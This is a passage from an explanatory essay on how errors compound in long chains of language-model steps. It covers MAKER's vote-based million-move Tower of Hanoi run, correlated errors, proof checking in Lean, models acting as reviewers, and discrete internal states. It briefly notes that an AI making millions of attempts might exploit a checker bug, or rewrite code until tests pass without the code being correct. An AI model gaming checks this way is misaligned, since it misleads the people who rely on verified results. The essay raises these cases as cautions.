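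Their working formula for the chance that all $N$ steps are right is

$$e^{-\beta_0 N\alpha^{N-1}},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the error rate for a single step and $\alpha$, slightly above 1, makes that rate grow with length. Other formulas fit about as well, but they all put the cliff at nearly the same length. If the program cuts the task into $j$ equal pieces and starts a new prompt for each, the exponent of $\alpha$ drops from $N-1$ to $N/j-1$.

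Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0.084%, $\alpha$ is 1.03 and the task has 80 steps. The model completes the whole task correctly 50% of the time when it works in one piece, 81% when the task is split into two pieces and 93.5% when it is split into 80 single steps. More splitting can't raise the figure, because every step still has a 0.084% chance of going wrong.

The actual gains were smaller because splitting the problem and merging the results also caused errors. Hou and colleagues had models multiply Pauli strings, which are rows of symbols from quantum mechanics. A model multiplies two rows position by position and tracks one overall factor, which any position can change. Splitting the rows into two pieces raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right from about 80 positions to 136, and splitting them into three raised it to 155. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less.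 Even when it had three correct partial results, it combined them correctly only 76% of the time, usually because it got the overall factor wrong.

Hou and colleagues attribute the cliff to correlated errors and reproduce it with a model from physics, in which mistakes at different positions influence one another like magnets. The model's cliff depends on their assumption that each new position interacts with all the others at full strength, and it disappears under the scaling physicists normally use. They leave the actual mechanism open.

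### MAKER and the million moves

Meyerson and colleagues added voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It treats every move as a separate task:

1. A program starts a new prompt with the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
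2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the answer if it is too long or has the wrong format.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Under the strategy, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it. Otherwise, the model makes the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. Since each call includes only one position, the model can't imitate its earlier mistakes, which rules out self-conditioning.

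The vote works as signal restoration for moves, because a wrong sample affects the next step only if it wins. Von Neumann had to build his voters from the same unreliable parts as the rest of the machine, but an ordinary program counts MAKER's votes and practically never miscounts.

### The chance that the right answer wins

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any order of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it must contain $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is

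$$p^{w+k}(1-p)^w.$$

Swapping right and wrong throughout gives an order in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

$$(1-p)^{w+k}p^w.$$

Whatever $w$ is, the winning order is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio therefore holds for the two outcomes as a whole. One answer eventually wins, so the chance that it is the right one is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

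At 99% step accuracy, $(1-p)/p$ is 1/99, and each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When 99% of votes are right, a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger, and reaching a lead of four takes an average of only 4.1 votes. Real models can do better than the formula predicts if their wrong votes are split among several answers.

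Voting this way requires small steps. A model that makes 1,000 moves per call, with 99% accuracy on each move, gets them all right about once in 23,000 calls, so collecting three matching correct answers would take about 70,000 calls.

### The actual run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a sample of steps. They then calculated the smallest vote lead that would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution, and what the run would cost at October 2025 prices.

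| Model | Error rate per step | Required lead | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | none |

They chose GPT-4.1 mini with $k=3$. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost half as much, but its hosting service was less reliable. The formula predicts a 99% chance of success at GPT-4.1 mini's error rate of 0.22%. One perfect run is weak evidence for that figure, since a system that succeeds 60% of the time could easily produce one. The votes are better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

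The exception was step 10,241, which needed 18 votes because the model often read a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, although disk 2 was on top. Some of these wrong answers added disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the program counted them as two different answers, which probably helped the right answer win.

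A pilot test had not revealed such steps. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. But if errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.22%, only about 0.05 steps would be expected to go wrong in both runs, and a sample of 10,000 can easily miss a kind of step that occurs once in 50,000. In the full run, before the program discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

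Discarding those answers brought the number down. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and the program rejected anything over 750. Its format check also tested more than format, because it rejected any position in which a disk from 1 to 20 was missing or duplicated. The million correct moves therefore depended partly on an exact check written for this puzzle.

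### When the samples share a mistake

If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right one only 23% of the time. Collecting more votes makes this worse, and a lead of ten lowers the figure to 2%. One such step among a million is enough to make the whole task fail.

Voting can work even if the right answer doesn't have a majority. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that voting can make a chain of any fixed length as reliable as desired if, at every step, the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer by some margin. The bound on the number of votes grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the bound.

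Agreement among the wrong answers can therefore matter as much as their number. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which a model is right 30% of the time, gives no answer 10% of the time and is wrong 60% of the time. The most common of 16 answers is right in only 7.4% of cases if all the wrong answers are the same, but in 88.7% if they are spread evenly over 32 different answers.

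Language models tend to repeat their mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which deals with competition mathematics, estimates that $N$ votes whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. Giving each voter a different problem-solving strategy in its prompt didn't solve the problem.

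Using different models makes the votes only partly independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models from seven families, asked to judge texts, provided about as much information as two independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority's shortfall may come partly from weak models outvoting the best one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors coincide more among models from the same developer and among accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

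### Too little context to notice a mistake

A million moves of the Tower of Hanoi were easier for this method than 168 moves of Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the method on this puzzle. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy and each call made one move. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with and without a required lead of three votes, and with the paper's own method, LEAD.

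| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It usually chose a correct move and then wrote down the new board incorrectly, leaving out one checker from a long row of identical ones. In the Tower of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy.

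Splitting the task so finely also keeps the model from noticing such a mistake. MAKER starts each call with a fresh prompt, which stops old errors from influencing the model but gives it only the damaged board, with no earlier board for comparison. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

LEAD gives some of that context back when a step looks difficult. The program prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, it has the model play eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and counts each remaining sequence's prediction for the disputed move as a vote.

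This works because a move that is hard at the start of a sequence can be easy in the middle of one. On the hardest move of a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Once it had the first move of a sequence right, it tended to get the rest right. Without combining sequences from neighbouring positions, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles with 13 checkers.

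LEAD prevents more errors than it repairs. It never takes back a move, so if all the initial answers agree on a wrong board, the error stays. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on 17 checkers that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial answers from 17 to 70. LEAD also uses more tokens than voting alone. For 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle with LEAD and 1.5 million with voting alone.

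Having a program count the checkers may be a simpler remedy for this puzzle. In the examples that Pushkin and Abbé print, the faulty boards have one checker too many or too few. MAKER's program rejected positions with a missing disk, but Pushkin and Abbé's voting comparison had no such filter. They doubt that discarding suspicious answers can stop systematic errors. That may be true in general, but a count would catch the errors in these examples.

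### Votes protect only what they cover

Pai and Xian also used voting in their MD5 experiment with 196 dependent calls. In the hardest version, they replaced the programs that did the arithmetic with a second copy of gpt-oss-120b. This worker model started each operation with an empty context and answered three times, and a program returned the majority answer.

If each answer were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, taking the majority of three answers would raise the chance of getting all 196 results right from 14% to 94%. The worker's typical mistake came after a large addition, when it had to subtract a multiple of $2^{32}$ to make the result fit into 32 bits and sometimes subtracted the wrong one. The other two answers usually outvoted the mistake. With this arrangement, the two models could compute the entire fingerprint without any exact arithmetic program.

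When a run failed, it was nearly always because the model in charge had put a wrong number into its next call. That model kept the numbers that pass between calls in its own context and copied them out without a vote. Correcting all of the worker's arithmetic did not fix these runs. In MAKER, by contrast, the vote covers both the move and the new position, and a program passes the winning position to the next call.

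### Who divides the task

All of these experiments used tasks that people already knew how to divide into steps. The prompts for MAKER and LEAD contained a winning strategy, and the MD5 algorithm is a published list of operations. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work on MAKER, describes the system as executing a known plan and names planning as the next step. For most long jobs, such as writing a large program or investigating a fraud, someone must first work out what the steps are.

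Meyerson and colleagues tried having models do this too, in a small experiment on multiplication. Some calls to GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. The program then repeated this on the smaller problems. Accuracy rose as the program required more votes, reaching 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but school textbooks explain how to break up a multiplication, so the models had probably seen good ways to do it many times.

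A model can make mistakes even when splitting a problem is simple. When Hou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to divide Pauli strings into three parts, it did so faithfully in only 76% of the problems. In less familiar tasks, a planner can also propose a step that is impossible to carry out. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a system that looks for a short series of operations to turn one list of numbers into another. A planner that did not account for the available operations proposed an intermediate list that none of them could produce, and the search failed at its first step.

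An impossible step can at least be noticed, because the system gets stuck. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) uses this kind of feedback. A manager model divides the work among several agents and can revise the remaining plan whenever one finishes. This can repair a bad split after a visible failure, but if an agent succeeds at the wrong thing, the manager gets little indication that the plan should change.

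Checking a plan before carrying it out is harder than checking a single move. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao (2026) observes that models reviewing plans are easily misled by plausible wording and overlook missing steps or steps that depend on results no other step produces. Hao instead represents a plan as a graph of steps and their connections, and trains a separate network to locate errors deliberately introduced into correct plans.

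This check can find a missing connection, but a fully connected plan can still misstate the request, as the online shop's plan for returns did. Voting on each later step would then only make the agents follow the mistaken plan more reliably, and so refuse refunds that the shop owes.

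## Using exact checkers and ordinary programs to contain errors

A vote measures only how often a model repeats an answer. If a task has a rule that separates right answers from wrong ones, an ordinary program can apply that rule. The model proposes a step, the program accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. Only accepted steps go into the next prompt. In this generate-and-check loop, the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote usually picks the wrong answer, but with an exact checker the model reaches the right one in 2.5 tries on average.

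### How a checker changes the arithmetic

Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the checker never makes a mistake. The average number of tries is $1/p$, so a step that succeeds 20% of the time takes five. A chain of 1,000 such steps takes about 5,000 tries, and the total rarely differs from that by more than 300. A longer chain takes more tries but doesn't become less accurate. Without a checker, the model would almost never complete even 20 steps without an error.

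The model needs far fewer attempts if the program can check each step before the model starts the next. With ten such steps, that takes about 50 attempts on average. If the program can check only the finished result, the model has to get all ten steps right in a single run, which takes 9.8 million runs on average.

The model must also be able to produce every step that the task requires. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the average total is

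$$\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{p_n}.$$

If one step in a 1,000-step chain has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the check, it needs a million tries on average, far more than the other 999 steps together. If the chance is zero, the loop never ends. With Zhou and Li's small model, for example, Lean prevented false results, but the model never produced a true one for it to accept.

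A step can also pass the check without bringing the model closer to a solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a program that checks only whether moves are legal will let a model move the smallest disk back and forth forever. The generate-and-check loop therefore needs a way to abandon a valid but useless path, which is why Miranda includes both backtracking and resampling among the ways a checker lets a model recover.

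Real checkers can make mistakes. Wrongly rejecting a good step only adds to the cost, but wrongly accepting a bad one puts an error into the chain. If the checker accepts a wrong step with probability $f$, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The table shows the chance that 1,000 accepted steps are all right, if the checker's mistakes are independent.

| Tries that are right | Perfect checker | Accepts 0.01% of wrong steps | Accepts 1% of wrong steps |
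|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 67% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| 99% | 100% | 99.9% | 90% |

A weak model needs a more accurate checker than a strong model does, because it makes more wrong attempts and the checker could mistakenly accept any of them.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics as well as a proof checker. A formal statement is a piece of code that expresses a mathematical claim exactly. For example, a number $a$ is even if some whole number $k$ satisfies $a = k+k$. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone takes $a = k+k$ and $b = m+m$, offers $k+m$ as the number required for $a+b$, and derives

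$$a+b = (k+m)+(k+m)$$

from the rules of addition. The kernel, the program at Lean's core, checks that every inference follows from an axiom, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already accepted. If the proof offered $k+m+1$ instead, the kernel would reject it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), describes the process as translating an argument all the way down to the axioms of mathematics and checking it there.

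The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a proof it accepts deserves complete trust even if the author is usually wrong. Later proofs can use an accepted theorem without repeating its proof. Hartnett points out in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that mathematicians can therefore break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence. Like a restored voltage, an accepted theorem stays exact however many times it is used.

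A careless or deceptive author can still make an unfinished Lean proof look complete by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof or declaring an axiom that assumes the result. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends stricter checks for them. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones. In the strictest check, a trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. According to its instructions, Comparator can also check the proof with a second kernel to guard against bugs in the official one.

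### Long proofs from autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to get from one corner to another never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls leading an online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove it in 2010. OpenAI's paper is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains that she had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

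Much longer proofs have also passed, including a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic used AI to write in 13 million lines of Lean. If one wrong line would have ruined the proof and nothing had caught errors, the AI could have made at most about one error per 19 million lines to have an even chance of success. No known language model comes close to that. The main difficulty was the proof's size. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes one attempt to compile the proof that quickly ran out of memory and another that succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

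These results contradict the claim that long chains of model outputs must fail. They don't show how often such searches succeed, because failed ones usually go unpublished. Faisal notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing time the Hirsch disproof took or how much its researchers guided the model.

A comparison within OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers also supports checking. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A sign error is small but can invalidate the later steps that depend on it. Three papers are too few to estimate how much Lean lowered the error rate, but Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign.

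### Calculation, compilers and tests

Sometimes a checker can be much simpler than Lean. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, disproved the Jacobian conjecture for three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space near each point, and the conjecture was that if it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function is reversible. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints Alpöge's formula. With $u = 1+xy$, the function sends $(x,y,z)$ to the point with coordinates

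$$u^3z + y^2u(1+3u),$$
$$y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(1+3u),$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.$$

Anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that the function sends both $(1,-1,5)$ and $(-1,2,8)$ to $(0,2,0)$, so it isn't reversible. An algebra program can confirm that the determinant is always −2. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the counterexample was short enough for other mathematicians to verify easily. Mathematicians had looked for one for decades, but a program can check it in moments, and mistakes made during the search don't affect the check.

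Software has checkers too, though most cover only part of what a program should do. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Many languages also give each value a type, such as a number or a date, and reject operations that mix types incorrectly. In the online shop example, a programmer could give order dates and delivery dates different types and make the refund function accept only delivery dates. The compiler would then reject the agent's faulty code. But the programmer would have to know that the refund period starts at delivery, and the agent had already lost that detail.

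Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A test in which a parcel takes a week to arrive and comes back on day 32 would expose the shop's mistake, but the faulty code would pass if every test used same-day delivery. Random tests also miss rare faults. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. An agent that rewrites its code until the tests pass can therefore end up with a program that is correct only on the tested cases.

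A system can also avoid an error by giving the calculation to an ordinary program. If a model sends 47 and 38 to a calculator to add, the calculator returns 85 and can't miss the carry. The model can still send the wrong numbers, as the model in charge did in Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment. Lean has a similar option for large calculations, called native evaluation, in which compiled code does the calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. According to the Lean Language Reference, anyone who relies on such a proof also has to trust Lean's compiler, and external checkers such as Comparator can't verify the proof.

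### Errors of specification

A checker certifies the statement it receives, which may differ from what people meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \geq 3.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

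A misstatement that makes the claim too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the target equal zero. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. For the target 20, the primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution, because $6-20$ gives 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 up, though it is a real solution only for 6. The proof of the altered version passed all six kernel checks.

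Reading the statement is a good defence when the statement is short. But Axiom, an AI company, used its system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is the proof itself, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. This is a good argument against accidental falsehoods like the Fermat example, but it doesn't protect against statements like Karazoupis's.

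Readers can also mistake which claim Lean has checked. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere without being smoothly equivalent to the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem proves one such space exists. The theorem doesn't cover the accompanying papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

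Even if the statement matches, the written proof may not be the one Lean checked. According to Scientific American, Lean verified OpenAI's result that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can produce infinite speeds. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but readers can't assume that each step of the paper is right. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one short statement with its formal version.

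A correct statement may have little to do with the practical question that motivated it. People cared about the Hirsch conjecture partly because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best use of limited resources, moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts expects the disproof to have little practical effect. Real programs use shortcuts that the theorem leaves out, and the smallest polytope in the construction has roughly $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions.

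Finally, checkers are software and have bugs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in how Lean handled text to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem display Lean's marks of approval. The fault was outside the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Xena mentions a separate bug in 2026 that affected the kernel. Such bugs matter more when models write the proofs, because a system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes may find a flaw in the checker before it finds a valid proof.

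### Models as checkers

Most office work has no exact checker, so developers often have a second model review the first one's steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They collected 1,000 runs by agents that searched the web, used software tools or served simulated customers. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. The experts also labelled later steps wrong if they depended on an error, until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. Twenty models then tried to reproduce the labels.

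The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of the labels. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. This model and the best open model both tended to call steps helpful when they weren't, which is the more harmful kind of mistake in a checker.

A separate group of experts, who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing suggestions from models, agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps. The best model was not far below this level of human agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself, since experts can reasonably differ on whether a fruitless search was sensible exploration or a mistake.

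On the longest quarter of runs, the models' accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, while their accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points. The best model remained relatively stable. A larger drop for the first error would be expected, because a reviewer has to judge every step up to and including the error correctly to locate it. If the reviewer is 95% accurate on every step, early or late, the chance of locating the error falls from 77% when it is at step 5 to 46% when it is at step 15.

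Even so, a fallible reviewer can be better than a vote. Fan and colleagues collected eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA questions. The most common answer was right 49.1% of the time, and at least one attempt was right 77.4% of the time. When the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 chose an attempt by judging both its result and its steps, it picked a right one 64.2% of the time, closing just over half the gap between those two figures. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B without reasoning, picked a right one 43.4% of the time, which was worse than taking the most common answer.

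### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

If checkers contain errors this well, AI should do best where exact checkers exist. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, they had leading agents write papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that the early answer from a new Epoch AI test is also "no".

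Such a gap is likely because a program that scores answers can reject bad ones while a model works, and developers can use the same program during training to reward good ones. Neither is possible in the same way for a research question, because an expert has to judge whether it was worth asking, which may take years.

The better designs for AI tests in the METR trial by Kinniment and colleagues suggest that open-ended work is improving too. The boundary is also less clear than the word "chasm" implies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did much worse at writing the code that serves models than at monitoring training runs. Yet programs can test much of that code, while monitoring seems to require more judgment.

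There is therefore good evidence for the gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. There is no common scale for theorems and research papers, so progress in designing tests can't be compared directly with a rise in the number of proofs that pass Lean. Many jobs also contain both kinds of work. A program can rerun a research paper's statistics and confirm that its cited works exist, but reviewers still have to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

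## What a new layer of abstraction over models would need

Each exact checker works for only one kind of task. Logic gates are more general, because engineers can build any digital machine from them without thinking about voltages. Some researchers want a comparable layer over AI models, so that people can build on model outputs without worrying about attention to irrelevant text or badly sampled tokens.

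### Dijkstra's test

Some programmers describe AI as the next layer of abstraction because they can now write instructions in ordinary words instead of code. Seemann (2026), in *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, tests this idea against the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that the purpose of abstraction is to "create a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise", not to be vague.

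Seemann thinks the translation from a higher level of abstraction to a lower one must at least be well-defined and deterministic. Programming languages mostly meet these requirements, although C leaves some behaviour unspecified. Prompts meet neither, because no rule determines which program a prompt stands for and the same prompt often produces different code. Seemann accepts that AI is an abstraction in the looser sense of letting people do more with less, but thinks overlooking the difference is dangerous.

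Determinism seems less important than the other condition. A sorting program that makes some choices at random takes a different route on every run but always returns the same sorted list, so its users can ignore the randomness. What users need is a result that reliably follows the layer's rules, and logic gates suggest three requirements for that:

- **Valid states:** there is a fixed set of allowed states, such as 0 and 1.
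- **Restoration:** every step returns a slightly disturbed state to the valid state it came from.
- **Negligible failures:** a step ends in the wrong valid state so rarely that users can ignore the possibility.

How rare errors must be depends on the length of the job. If a user can accept failure in 1% of jobs, a job of 1,000 steps allows about one error per 100,000 steps, and a job of a million steps allows about one per 100 million.

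A prompt in ordinary language doesn't meet any of these requirements. English has no fixed list of meanings for "return it within 30 days", and nothing changes a loose paraphrase back to the original policy. Laban and colleagues' editing experiment showed that failures are also common. MAKER came much closer in the Tower of Hanoi, though its layer covers only that puzzle. The puzzle's rules fix the valid positions, the vote discards stray answers, and errors were rare enough for a million moves.

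### Discrete messages between modules

Some proposals change the network itself. Many networks consist of modules that send vectors to one another, and Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) made these messages discrete in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*. All the modules share a codebook, a list of vectors learned along with the rest of the network. The method cuts each message into segments and replaces each segment with the nearest codebook entry. If the entries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), segments of (0.9, 0.2) and (1.1, −0.1) both become (1, 0). Liu and colleagues compare this to the word "cat", which lets people communicate even if they imagine cats differently.

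With 15 segments and 30 entries, there are $30^{15}$ possible messages, or about $10^{22}$. Adding a sixteenth segment would multiply this by 30, while adding a thirty-first entry would multiply it by only 1.6. But a message still carries at most 74 bits, so the modules lose some of the detail that an unrounded vector could carry.

Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how far a network's average result on its training examples can differ from its result on new ones. Without rounding, this limit includes a noise term and grows with the length of the vectors. Rounding removes both the noise term and the dependence on length. In experiments, rounding also helped several types of network handle unfamiliar situations substantially better. These results concern new inputs and don't show how accuracy changes over a long chain.

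The method restores only the messages. In the transformer version, which rounds the results of attention in the last two layers, the output of the attention step is

$$x + q(a),$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the step, $a$ is the result of attention and $q$ is the rounding. Any disturbance in $x$ passes through unrounded. The codebook also has no guaranteed noise margin. With the two entries above, segments of (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) are almost identical but become different messages.

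In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead made the network's internal state discrete. Their model has to find the value of every variable in a set of linked formulas, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and an answer counts only if every value is right. In one example, the model adds 20 and 2 to get 22, adds 2 and 6 to get 8, and multiplies the two results to get 176, which leaves a remainder of 15.

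The same transformer block runs repeatedly, with more passes for larger problems, and the state returns to discrete values on every pass. The researchers also introduced errors during training so that the model would learn to correct them. After training on problems with up to 32 variables, the model solved problems several times larger with perfect accuracy. Models that wrote out their steps quickly became less accurate on problems larger than those they had trained on.

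This comes close to meeting all three requirements, but the task made that easier. Every variable has one of 23 values, and the training supplied correct intermediate results, so the researchers had to know the valid states and a way to solve the task in advance. Nobody has a list of valid states for a customer's complaint or a research question.

*Weights to Code* (2026) describes a more thorough version of the same idea. Its training method gradually turns a transformer's continuous calculation into a fully discrete one. Researchers can then extract a program from it as ordinary code, which existing computers run exactly.

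### Networks that settle into stable states

A network can also restore its state without a codebook. Take a rule that replaces a number $z$ with

$$1.5z - 0.5z^3.$$

Starting from 0.8, the rule gives 0.944, then 0.995, then 1.000, and stays there. Starting from −0.8, it ends at −1. The rule is the same as von Neumann's majority vote with a voter that makes no errors, if $z$ is twice the amount by which the signal's probability of being correct exceeds one half. The values 1 and −1 are stable fixed points. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines a fixed point as a state that the update leaves unchanged, and calls it stable if nearby states converge to it. A stable fixed point is one kind of attractor, a region towards which a system's states move.

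Attractors remove all the noise only if they are separate points. As *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) explains, a network with separate attractors keeps erasing small disturbances, so its state doesn't drift. If the attractors form a continuous line, as they might in a network that stores an angle, the network corrects movements away from the line but not along it. The variance of the resulting error is proportional to

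$$\frac{KT}{N},$$

where $K$ is the number of directions in which the state can slide, $T$ is the elapsed time and $N$ is the size of the network. A larger network drifts more slowly but still drifts.

Researchers have used attractors to clean up the states of artificial networks since at least *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018). A recent version reasons this way. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained a network that applies the same block of layers over and over to an internal state, with the puzzle as a constant input. They measured how nearly the state had settled by how much the next pass would change it:

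$$\|f(z;x)-z\|,$$

where $z$ is the state, $x$ is the puzzle and $f$ is one pass. Training with random starting states and added noise made the right attractors easier to reach. In tests, the network could also start from several random states and favour the results that had settled best.

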